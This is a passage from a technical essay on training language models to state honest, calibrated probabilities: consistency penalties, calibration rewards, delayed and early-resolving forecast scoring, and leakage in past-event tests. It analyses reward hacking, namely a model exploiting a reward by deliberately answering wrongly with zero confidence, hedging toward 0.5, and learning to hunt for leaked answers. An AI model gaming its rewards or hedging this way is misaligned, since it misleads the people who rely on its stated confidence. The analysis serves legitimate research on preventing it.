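An experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) combines labels on some questions with a consistency penalty on others. The penalty is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's probabilities, such as the 0.1 per ticket from the earlier answers of 0.8 and 0.4 to a statement and its negation. The bettor can also trade between two formats of the same question, such as yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English. Answers of 0.9 and 0.5 would then give a profit of 0.2 per ticket.

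Dragonevskiy trained the model Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with this penalty and four times without it. Both versions also learned from labels on real-world facts. The tests used new facts and chains of comparisons, which require the model to combine several stated relations.

| | Original model | Labels on facts | Labels on facts and the bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
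| Average profit across formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The bettor nearly eliminated the inconsistency on negations, but the four runs differed in ways the averages don't show. The best run answered 97.5 percent of the chains correctly and was also consistent. In two others, accuracy on the chains fell to chance.

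Dragonevskiy found that the model's probabilities had collapsed in two ways. In one, every probability was 0.5. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and agreed with each other but no longer followed the truth. The bettor could exploit neither, because training included only bets on negations and on differences between formats.

The training included labels on the facts, and its loss there was the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. In the runs without the bettor, these labels also raised accuracy on the chains from 72 to 95 percent. Once the bettor's penalty applied to other propositions, generalization from the facts was too weak to prevent collapse in half the runs. Dragonevskiy says the training lacked a calibration term. More exactly, it lacked labels on the propositions that the bettor was trading.

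### Adding labels to the propositions in the bets

In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy kept the labeled facts and the bettor's penalty and added an anchor. This loss term applied the Brier score to the propositions traded by the bettor whose truth was known, including their negations and paraphrases. Propositions about fictional entities stayed unlabeled because 0.5 is an honest answer to those.

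Eight of ten runs met the stability criterion that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one clearly got worse and one missed with 84 percent accuracy on the chains, where 85 was required. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for the control runs, which had neither the bettor nor the anchor. The median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for the control runs.

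Besides adding the anchor, Dragonevskiy reduced the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3. Restoring it to 1 in four further runs still gave 95.1 percent accuracy on the chains, so the lower weight doesn't explain the recovery. But the second experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best validation results, judged partly by accuracy on labeled facts. This could discard a collapsed version, so some of the added stability may come from this second use of labels.

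To separate the effects of the anchor and the bettor, Dragonevskiy trained another version with the anchor alone. The profit on negations fell from 0.282 to 0.118, since labels on a statement and its negation already push the two probabilities towards a sum of 1. The profit across formats was 0.137, compared with 0.116 for the control, and it fell to 0.041 only when the bettor was added. So the bettor made the answers agree across formats, and the labels tied those answers to the truth.

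The same settings were less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell to zero, but the runs failed the criteria for stability and for accuracy on the original task. One of four runs fell to 51.3 percent accuracy on facts, and another missed the stability threshold by 0.011. Dragonevskiy then tried a smaller weight on the bettor and, separately, a larger weight on the anchor. All four of these runs avoided these failures, but two runs per setting are too few to show much more than that stable settings exist.

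The 7-billion-parameter model also shows why low inconsistency can be misleading. Before any of this training, it already had a median profit near zero on the main set of bets, but it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on almost everything. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence was misplaced confidence.

One study of small models shows that a consistency objective can push a model to 0.5 on some questions while it learns from correct labels on others. The study also gives fair evidence that labels on the traded propositions help. That evidence is stronger because Phi-3.5, a model from another family, gave similar results, with five of six runs stable. The study can't show how often a large model would collapse, because the questions came from a few templates and each condition had at most ten runs.

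It also leaves open whether an anchor protects unlabeled propositions that the model knows something about. The unlabeled propositions that were traded were fictional, so the model could not know anything about them. The chains come closest to testing this, and accuracy on them averaged 91.4 percent with the anchor and the bettor, slightly below the control's 94.0 percent.

Work on mathematical reasoning also combines a few labels with label-free rewards. *TraPO* (2025) rewards answers to labeled problems for being correct and answers to unlabeled problems for agreeing with the model's own consensus. It uses the labeled problems to judge which consensus rewards to trust. With 10 percent of the labels, it performs nearly as well as training on all of them. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoMin* that their method, using the same share of labels, does better than full supervision.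 These results are encouraging for accuracy, but a model can give more correct answers without stating better probabilities.

### Does calibration carry over to unfamiliar questions?

The most direct evidence on generalization comes from models that learn to state their confidence on one kind of question and then face another. The best-known method is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

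z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The first term rewards correct answers and the second is the Brier score.

The correctness term is necessary because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier score alone, it could score perfectly by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the Brier term must have no more weight than the correctness term to rule this out. Suppose the model's best answer has a 20 percent chance of being right. With equal weights, that answer scores 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 on average, while a deliberate error scores 0. With double weight on the Brier term, the best answer scores 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12, which is worse than the deliberate error. Tan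 and colleagues found that models can learn to exploit such rewards on practical data sets.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The last column is the Brier loss from stating the model's overall accuracy on the dataset as the confidence for every answer.

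| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss | Brier loss of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
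| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Some of the calibration carried over to the six unfamiliar sets, where the average error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 for one trained only on whether its answers were correct. But the stated confidence beat the constant report on only one of those sets, TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy happened to be close to its accuracy in training.

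The errors on the last two sets go in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, only 8.7 percent of answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.087 of the error of 0.30. The rest must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, only 12.1 percent of answers were right, so most of the error must come from overconfidence. This pattern would fit a model that learned a confidence level suited to HotpotQA and adjusted it too little elsewhere. On the easy questions, hedging and an honest misjudgment of the model's own ability would look the same.

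The model's confidence values were often wrong, but they still helped rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 on the other sets. Guessing would give 0.5.

Later studies repeated the method with other models and tried to improve it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask the model for its confidence twice, first before reasoning, when it estimates how often it would solve the problem, and again after answering, when it estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, add a stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values. *Beyond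 Binary Rewards* also tried a short preparatory stage with examples of reasoning about uncertainty. The table gives calibration errors for models trained on mathematics. For unfamiliar questions, each figure is an average over the study's other test sets.

| Study and model size | Original model, unfamiliar questions | RLCR, mathematics | RLCR, unfamiliar questions | Improved version, unfamiliar questions |
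|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, 7 billion | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30 billion | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 billion | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The test sets differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but training with labels on mathematics consistently removes a good part of the calibration error on other questions. Substantial error remains even with the improved methods, and it is larger than the averages on the hardest questions. On SimpleQA, Finlay and colleagues' smaller model was right about 5 percent of the time, and its calibration error was 0.55 with RLCR and 0.30 with their own method.

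Wang and colleagues also found the problem within mathematics. When a model trained with RLCR moved from MATH-500 to a harder set, its accuracy fell by 39.1 percent but its average confidence fell by only 9.7 percent. They attribute this to the model's behavior before reinforcement learning, when it gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 percent of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen confidence reports that the model produces during training.

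Suppose the right confidence is 0.4 and the model says 0.95 in 99 percent of its attempts and 0.4 in the rest. Under the formula of Wang and colleagues, the push towards 0.4 is about 25 times weaker than if the model tried both values equally often. A model can therefore remain far from honest even when every training question has a label and a strictly proper score gives honest confidence the best expected score.

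### Calibration that comes from a constant answer

A low calibration error on a new kind of question doesn't always mean the model's confidence is informative. Finlay and colleagues trained one version of the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before answering. Its calibration error on mathematics was 0.023, almost the lowest in the study, but its AUROC was 0.508. It was right 82.8 percent of the time, and its Brier loss of 0.143 is almost exactly what it would get by reporting 0.828 on every problem. Calibration error alone doesn't reveal this, so tests of transfer also need the Brier score or a measure of ranking.

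### Which parts of the skill transfer

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often answers with a given level of agreement were correct, and taught the model to state that frequency as its confidence. On unseen school mathematics problems, the calibration error of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The models improved less on medical and legal questions, which were not part of the training.

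The second task was choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone didn't reliably improve performance on both, although it should have if the model had learned to judge its own knowledge. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains, which suggests that training on one task partly teaches the model a way of answering that task.

How well calibration transfers also depends on the training questions. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), training on HotpotQA improved confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on medical cases did not help on HotpotQA. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes that estimate confidence from a model's internal activations. The probes transferred between similar data sets, but inconsistently across factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

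Some developers train a separate model to estimate confidence, but the model that gives the answers may later change. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) applied such an estimator to models trained in different ways. The estimator improved the confidence estimates of an RLCR model after 40 training steps, but less consistently after more steps. Labels collected for one version of a model may therefore protect less against hedging in the next version.

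### When only the easy questions have labels

Labels on easy questions are also weak because the model gets nearly all of those questions right. If its accuracy on the labeled questions is 97 percent, a probe that always reports 0.97 has a Brier loss of only 0.03, even though it has learned nothing about how the model represents uncertainty. If accuracy falls to 40 percent on harder questions, the same report has a loss of about 0.56, more than twice the loss from always reporting 0.5.

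Hager and colleagues studied this case with three models that each answered more than 90 percent of the labeled science and common-sense questions correctly. Their remedy was to weaken the model temporarily, either by adding random noise inside it or by training it to forget some of what it knew. They then trained a probe on the weakened model's activations and its right and wrong answers. When they applied this probe to the original model, the probe's confidence estimates on GPQA and another hard set were considerably better calibrated than those of a probe trained without the weakening, with little loss on easy questions. The method assumes that artificial doubt closely resembles real doubt inside the model. The improvement suggests that it does to some extent, at least for multiple-choice science questions.

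*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Training improved accuracy less the further the test questions were from the training level, whether they were harder or easier.

Canavan and colleagues lacked labels for the hard questions, so they trained a probe to minimize the loss of contrast-consistent search on those questions plus an ordinary supervised loss on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They hoped the easy labels would steer the probe away from features unrelated to truth. The combination helped only some of the time.

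The easy labels alone did surprisingly well in one of their tests, ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. However, probes of this kind were also among the methods that were overconfident about political opinions. As in the RLCR results, a probe that ranks answers well may still assign them the wrong level of confidence.

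### When a weaker model supplies the labels

If people can't label the hard questions, a developer may have a weaker but trusted model label them and train a stronger model on those labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well calibrated the stronger model can be. The more closely the stronger model imitates the weaker one, the closer its calibration error comes to the weaker model's.

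Suppose the teacher is right on 90 percent of a group of questions but reports 0.7 on all of them. A student that copies it perfectly also reports 0.7, which is 0.2 too low, so it hedges as much as the teacher does. A student that differs from the teacher could be better or worse calibrated, and the developer can't tell which without labels on those questions.

### Using the labels that exist

A developer with labels for several kinds of question can at least measure how well honesty generalizes by leaving one kind out of training and testing the model on it. The test is more informative if the omitted questions are harder than the rest, as unlabeled questions usually are. But the omitted questions still differ in kind from the unlabeled ones, and the results on SimpleQA show how far a model's calibration on one set of questions can differ from the average.

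If the developer can afford to label any of the hard questions, labeling a random sample of them restores the incentive not to hedge, which labels on easy questions can't provide. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which unlabeled problems a developer should pay to have annotated, and aims for those that improve training most. To discourage hedging, the developer must also give every hard question some chance of being checked.

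## Does it help to wait until outcomes arrive?

Some labels that nobody can buy today will arrive by themselves. Nobody knows yet who will win next year's election, but an evaluator can store a forecast, wait for the result and compute the score then. If the evaluator discounts late scores by a fixed factor d, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a Brier loss of

d[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

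As with spot checks, the discount factor multiplies the whole loss, so the honest report is still the best one, but the incentive to give it is smaller. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.9, reporting 0.5 instead adds 0.16 to the expected loss if the score arrives at once. If the score arrives after ten years and is discounted by 10 percent a year, the increase is 0.056.

The factor must be the same for both answers, though. Suppose forecasters are asked whether two countries will sign a treaty within four years, and the countries will sign after one year if they sign at all. An evaluator who scores each forecast as soon as the answer is known gives a "yes" a weight of 0.9 and a "no" a weight of 0.656. A forecaster who thinks the probability of signing is 0.5 then maximizes their expected score by reporting 0.9/(0.9 + 0.656), or about 0.58. Waiting until the four years are over to score any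 forecast removes this distortion.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that waits one day for outcomes. Each evening, a language model searches the web and gives probabilities for about 500 questions, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a narrow range. The system stores the forecasts along with the searches and reasoning behind them. The next evening, it looks up the answers, computes the Brier losses and updates the model. Over eight days of training, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

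On average, the system could not retrieve an outcome for 36 percent of the questions at the scheduled time, and it discarded them. Some websites published late, and some events may have been postponed or canceled. If a website promptly reports that something happened but publishes nothing when it didn't, discarding the questions without outcomes biases the rest towards "yes".

### Scores that arrive too late or never

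A person may care today about a score that will arrive in 2035, but training can't use that score until it exists, because the optimizer needs it to compute the gradient that changes the model. The score on a question that resolves in 2035 therefore can't affect a model that its developer retires in 2027. Honesty learned on questions that resolve sooner may carry over to the later question, but as with labels on mathematics, nothing guarantees this.

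Even a month's delay slows training. If Han and colleagues had used questions that resolve in 30 days, the first update would have come after a month. Asking new questions every day would have produced daily scores from then on, but each score would have been for a forecast made by a month-old version of the model. Some developers avoid the wait by using a substitute for the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses the current market price.

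Waiting doesn't help with questions that never resolve, such as whether two governments that signed a treaty would have gone to war without it. An evaluator can do better by asking before the governments decide, when a forecaster can give one probability of war if they sign and another if they don't. As in a decision market, only the forecast whose condition is met gets a score. The forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting both probabilities honestly, as long as either decision is possible and the forecasts don't influence it. But nobody observes the difference between the two probabilities, and even accurate probabilities don't show the treaty's effect, since governments that sign may have been less likely to fight anyway.

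Waiting alone doesn't settle contested questions, such as whether a policy succeeded. An evaluator can appoint a panel to decide, but forecasters then score best by predicting the panel's verdict, whatever they think of the policy.

Ordinary questions can also be resolved incorrectly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial decisions about outcomes. They also cite error rates of 1 to 5 percent when a language model looks up the answers. Such errors reward caution. If 5 percent of recorded outcomes are wrong and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula implies that a forecaster can improve its average logarithmic score by keeping every forecast between 0.09 and 0.91.

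### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions of the form "Will X happen by the end of 2030?" at the start of 2025. Each event has a probability of 0.3, and the forecaster knows this. Suppose 300 of the events happen by the deadline, half of them by the end of 2027. An evaluator who collects the resolved questions at the end of 2027 finds 150, all with the answer "yes", because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2030 is over.

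| Report on every question | Brier loss on the 150 questions resolved by 2027 | Brier loss on all 1,000 questions after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

In 2027, the hedge scores better than the honest report, and a report of 1 scores best. Collecting more questions doesn't help, because every additional resolved question also has the answer "yes".

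In practice, some answers of "no" also arrive early, when an event becomes impossible. If a is the share of "yes" cases that have resolved by the scoring date and b is the share of "no" cases, the best report is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

With p = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, that is 0.68.

The wording of a question can reverse the bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in a set of resolved questions assembled in 2025, the answer could only be "no". A model with the assembly date can work this out without forecasting. They found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published data set had resolved early, and that at least 10 percent in another were trivial for this reason.

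An evaluator can remove the bias by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date. The evaluator would then leave a question about whether X will happen by the end of 2030 out of the 2027 set, even if X has already happened. To get some feedback sooner, the evaluator can ask for separate probabilities that X will happen by the end of 2026, by the end of 2027, and so on. If X hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the first two forecasts resolve as "no", while the longer-range ones stay open and unscored.

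### Training on events that have already happened

Most developers avoid the wait by taking a model whose training data end on a certain date and asking it about events that took place afterwards. The outcomes are already known but aren't in the training data, so developers can score the forecasts immediately against what actually happened.

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used an early version of this method in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. They had a model write several forecasts for each Polymarket question, then trained it to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. This improved its forecasts, but ranking forecasts this way favors exaggeration, unlike a proper score. If an event has a probability of 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 0.6 whenever the event happens, which is 60 percent of the time.

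Later the same year, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score itself as the reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and in a second experiment added 100,000 software-generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date before the scheduled close and showed the model news headlines from before that date. They trained on each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcomes.

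Turtel and colleagues tested on 1,265 later questions. They included only questions that had been due to close by the time they assembled the set, which corrects for early resolution. Of the two trained versions in the table, one used the ReMax algorithm and the other used a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
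| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices at the same time | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes made a small model slightly better than o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, but still much worse than the market.

### How an algorithm can undo a proper score

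Turtel and colleagues modified GRPO because the standard version made the model overconfident. GRPO samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With this division, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 percent without it.

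A group of reports that are all close to 0.8 shows why. If the event happens, their Brier losses are all near 0.04. If it doesn't, the losses are near 0.64 and differ from each other about four times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both cases the same spread, so a "no" loses three quarters of its influence relative to a "yes". In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that this changes the probability the model is trained towards. To get the new probability, they divide each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

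If the evidence supports 0.8 and the model already reports 0.8, the new target is about 0.94. Once the model reports 0.94, the target rises to about 0.98, and it keeps moving towards 1. The Brier score is still strictly proper, but the model no longer learns from it alone. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, removing the division improved both the Brier and logarithmic scores and left accuracy about the same. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, also report that reinforcement learning with rewards of this kind makes calibration worse in practice.

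### Questions written from the news

Prediction markets offer too few questions for large training runs, so developers now generate questions from news articles. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 such questions, using the logarithmic score. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

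In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 articles into 52,183 short-answer questions, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and a confidence. Under the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, it answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40 percent of samples.

That reward favors guessing only slightly. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, given with 10 percent confidence, scores 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" scores 0. Chandak and colleagues added another point for each correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025.

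Other systems also train the model to find its own evidence. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 past Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so that a model can research each event as it stood on several earlier dates. None of the 12 models tested matched the market's forecasts. The best had a Brier score of 0.546, against the market's 0.498, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

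*AlphaBet* used the same environment to train a 106-billion-parameter model, and scored the model's forecasts of each event from several dates against that event's outcome. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when training used a single date per event. Several forecasts of one event provide more practice at judging evidence, but they share a single outcome, so the developer learns less about calibration from them than from the same number of separate events.

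In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to both search and forecast, using more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If these were all yes-or-no questions, always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25 and beaten both.

### How the answers leak

A past event is a fair test only if the model has no access to the outcome. Search engines make this hard to ensure, even with a date filter. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a page may show recent headlines beside an old article. Search rankings also reflect later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fixed archives of dated news,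 such as the one in *Forecast-Dojo*, avoid many of these problems.

Leaks can also come from the model's own training data, which may include some information from after the cutoff its developer publishes. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told this model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, and *AlphaBet* used only events after its base model's release for training.

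Questions written with hindsight can reveal their own answers. One data set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is "yes". To measure such clues, Paleka and colleagues trained a small text classifier from 2021 on data sets of past questions, without giving it any news. It reached up to 80 percent accuracy on news-derived questions with four options, where guessing gives 25 percent, but only 55 percent on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where guessing gives 50.

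Leaks damage training as well as testing. In Chandak and colleagues' data, over 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for clues. *Future-as-Label* reduces the problem by writing each question from articles published before the forecast date and using later articles only to find the answer.

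A test on past events can also reward gambling, even without leaks, because many outcomes in a given year depend on the same few events, such as an election. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one coin is flipped repeatedly. It lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.5 for every flip has a log loss of 0.69 per flip. One who always reports 2/3 expects a loss of 0.64 if the coin favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails. The honest forecast does better on average, but a forecaster who bets on the side the coin favors will beat it. The top model in a large comparison may therefore rank first because of a lucky bet, so evaluators need to repeat the test over separate periods.

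### How the best systems compare with skilled forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on the questions forecasting tournaments usually ask. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed baseline.

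Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that judgment in August in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), when AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest.

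These results don't show how much training on outcomes contributed. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the most successful approach in tournaments had until then combined an off-the-shelf language model with specialized tools for gathering information. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) considers it an open question how far the success extends to less traditional questions, such as conditional ones.

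### From weeks to years

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short-term forecasts. The test events in *Forecast-Dojo* opened and closed within three months, and the questions in *Future-as-Label* resolved within days or weeks. A model that does well on such questions can still be badly wrong about the next five years.

Suppose an event has a 2 percent chance of happening in any given month, and a model assigns it 1 percent. On a question about next month, the error adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss, which no realistic test could detect. Over five years, the true probability is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.70, while the model's monthly estimate implies 0.45, so the error adds about 0.06. A model that has learned from monthly questions to give low probabilities to dramatic events may also do so for longer deadlines, where low probabilities no longer fit.

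In *AlphaBet*, training on several dates per event improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the close, and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before it. The larger gain on earlier forecasts is encouraging, though these were still made only weeks or months ahead.

Training on questions in date order may hinder long-range forecasting. Developers sort questions this way so that a model doesn't learn an event's outcome before having to forecast it. But by the time the model reaches a question, it has already learned from everything that resolved shortly before. Paleka and colleagues point out that this only teaches the model to predict a short way ahead. They also cite research on financial markets suggesting that success at short horizons may not carry over to longer ones.

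Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions about events up to 2028, but without outcomes they could only check whether its answers were consistent. They report that consistency violations fell by 44 percent on one measure and 19 percent on another. A post about the model, *OpenForecaster*, reports smaller improvements of 15 and 4 percent, and an increase in violations of the negation check. Even a large improvement in consistency would not show that the long-range forecasts had become more accurate, since a forecaster who knows nothing can be perfectly consistent.

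To score a ten-year forecast today, a developer would need a model whose training data ended at least ten years ago. Newer models have training data that end closer to their release dates, which leaves a shorter period for testing.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. This suggests that short-range skill can carry over to longer periods on some topics, but the study covers only human forecasters and two slow-moving subjects.

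## Can a forecast be scored against a later forecast?

A question about 2035 won't have an answer for years, but forecasters can return to it next year with another year's evidence. An evaluator can then score today's forecast against next year's without waiting for 2035, and can do the same for a question that will never resolve. The later forecast is called a reference forecast because it is used in place of the outcome.

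### Why a better informed forecast can replace the outcome

Let q be today's report and r the later one, and let the loss be the squared distance (q − r)². Today's forecaster doesn't know r but can work out its average, E[r], and its variance. The expected loss is

(q − E[r])² + Var(r).

The report affects only the first term, so the forecaster does best by reporting E[r], the later forecast they expect on average. The score rewards honesty only if E[r] equals the forecaster's own belief p.

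The earlier forecaster's probability equals the average later forecast if the later forecaster knows everything the earlier one knew, interprets it the same way, and reports honestly. Suppose the earlier forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.9, so that it should happen on 90 of 100 such occasions. New evidence then divides the occasions into 75 on which the probability is 0.98 and 25 on which it is 0.66. The event should happen on 73.5 of the first group and 16.5 of the second, which adds up to 90, so the average later forecast is still 0.9. The earlier forecaster can expect the forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

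| Report at a belief of 0.9 | Expected loss against the outcome | Expected loss against the later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 (hedge) | 0.25 | 0.179 |
| Cost of hedging | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Scoring against a later forecast restores the full penalty for hedging, although nobody has observed an outcome. The comparison is also less noisy, because later forecasts vary less than outcomes, which are always 0 or 1. In this example, the evaluator needs only about a fifth as many questions to detect the hedge with the same confidence.

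### When the later forecasters hedge too

If the later forecaster answers 0.5 to everything, the loss for a report of q is (q − 0.5)². Someone who honestly reports 0.9 then loses 0.16, and someone who hedges by reporting 0.5 loses nothing. The penalty is the same size as before, but it now falls on the honest forecaster. If every forecaster expects the next one to say 0.5, each does best by saying 0.5.

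Tests of consistency over time cannot detect hedging. They check for forecasts that move in a predictable direction, so a forecast that never moves passes all of them, whether it stays at 0.5 or 0.9.

Milder hedging can also build up. Suppose a chain of forecasters all believe the probability is 0.9, and an evaluator scores each forecast against the next one and the last against the outcome. Each forecaster correctly predicts what the next will report, then reports a number a tenth of the way from that prediction to 0.5.

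| Links from the outcome | Report | Extra loss against the next link | Extra loss against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.0002 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.00003 | 0.123 |

Ten links from the outcome, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 reports 0.64. The evaluator would barely notice, because each report is close to the next one. As the chain gets longer, the measured error of the earliest report shrinks while its actual error grows.

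### Predictions that learn from later predictions

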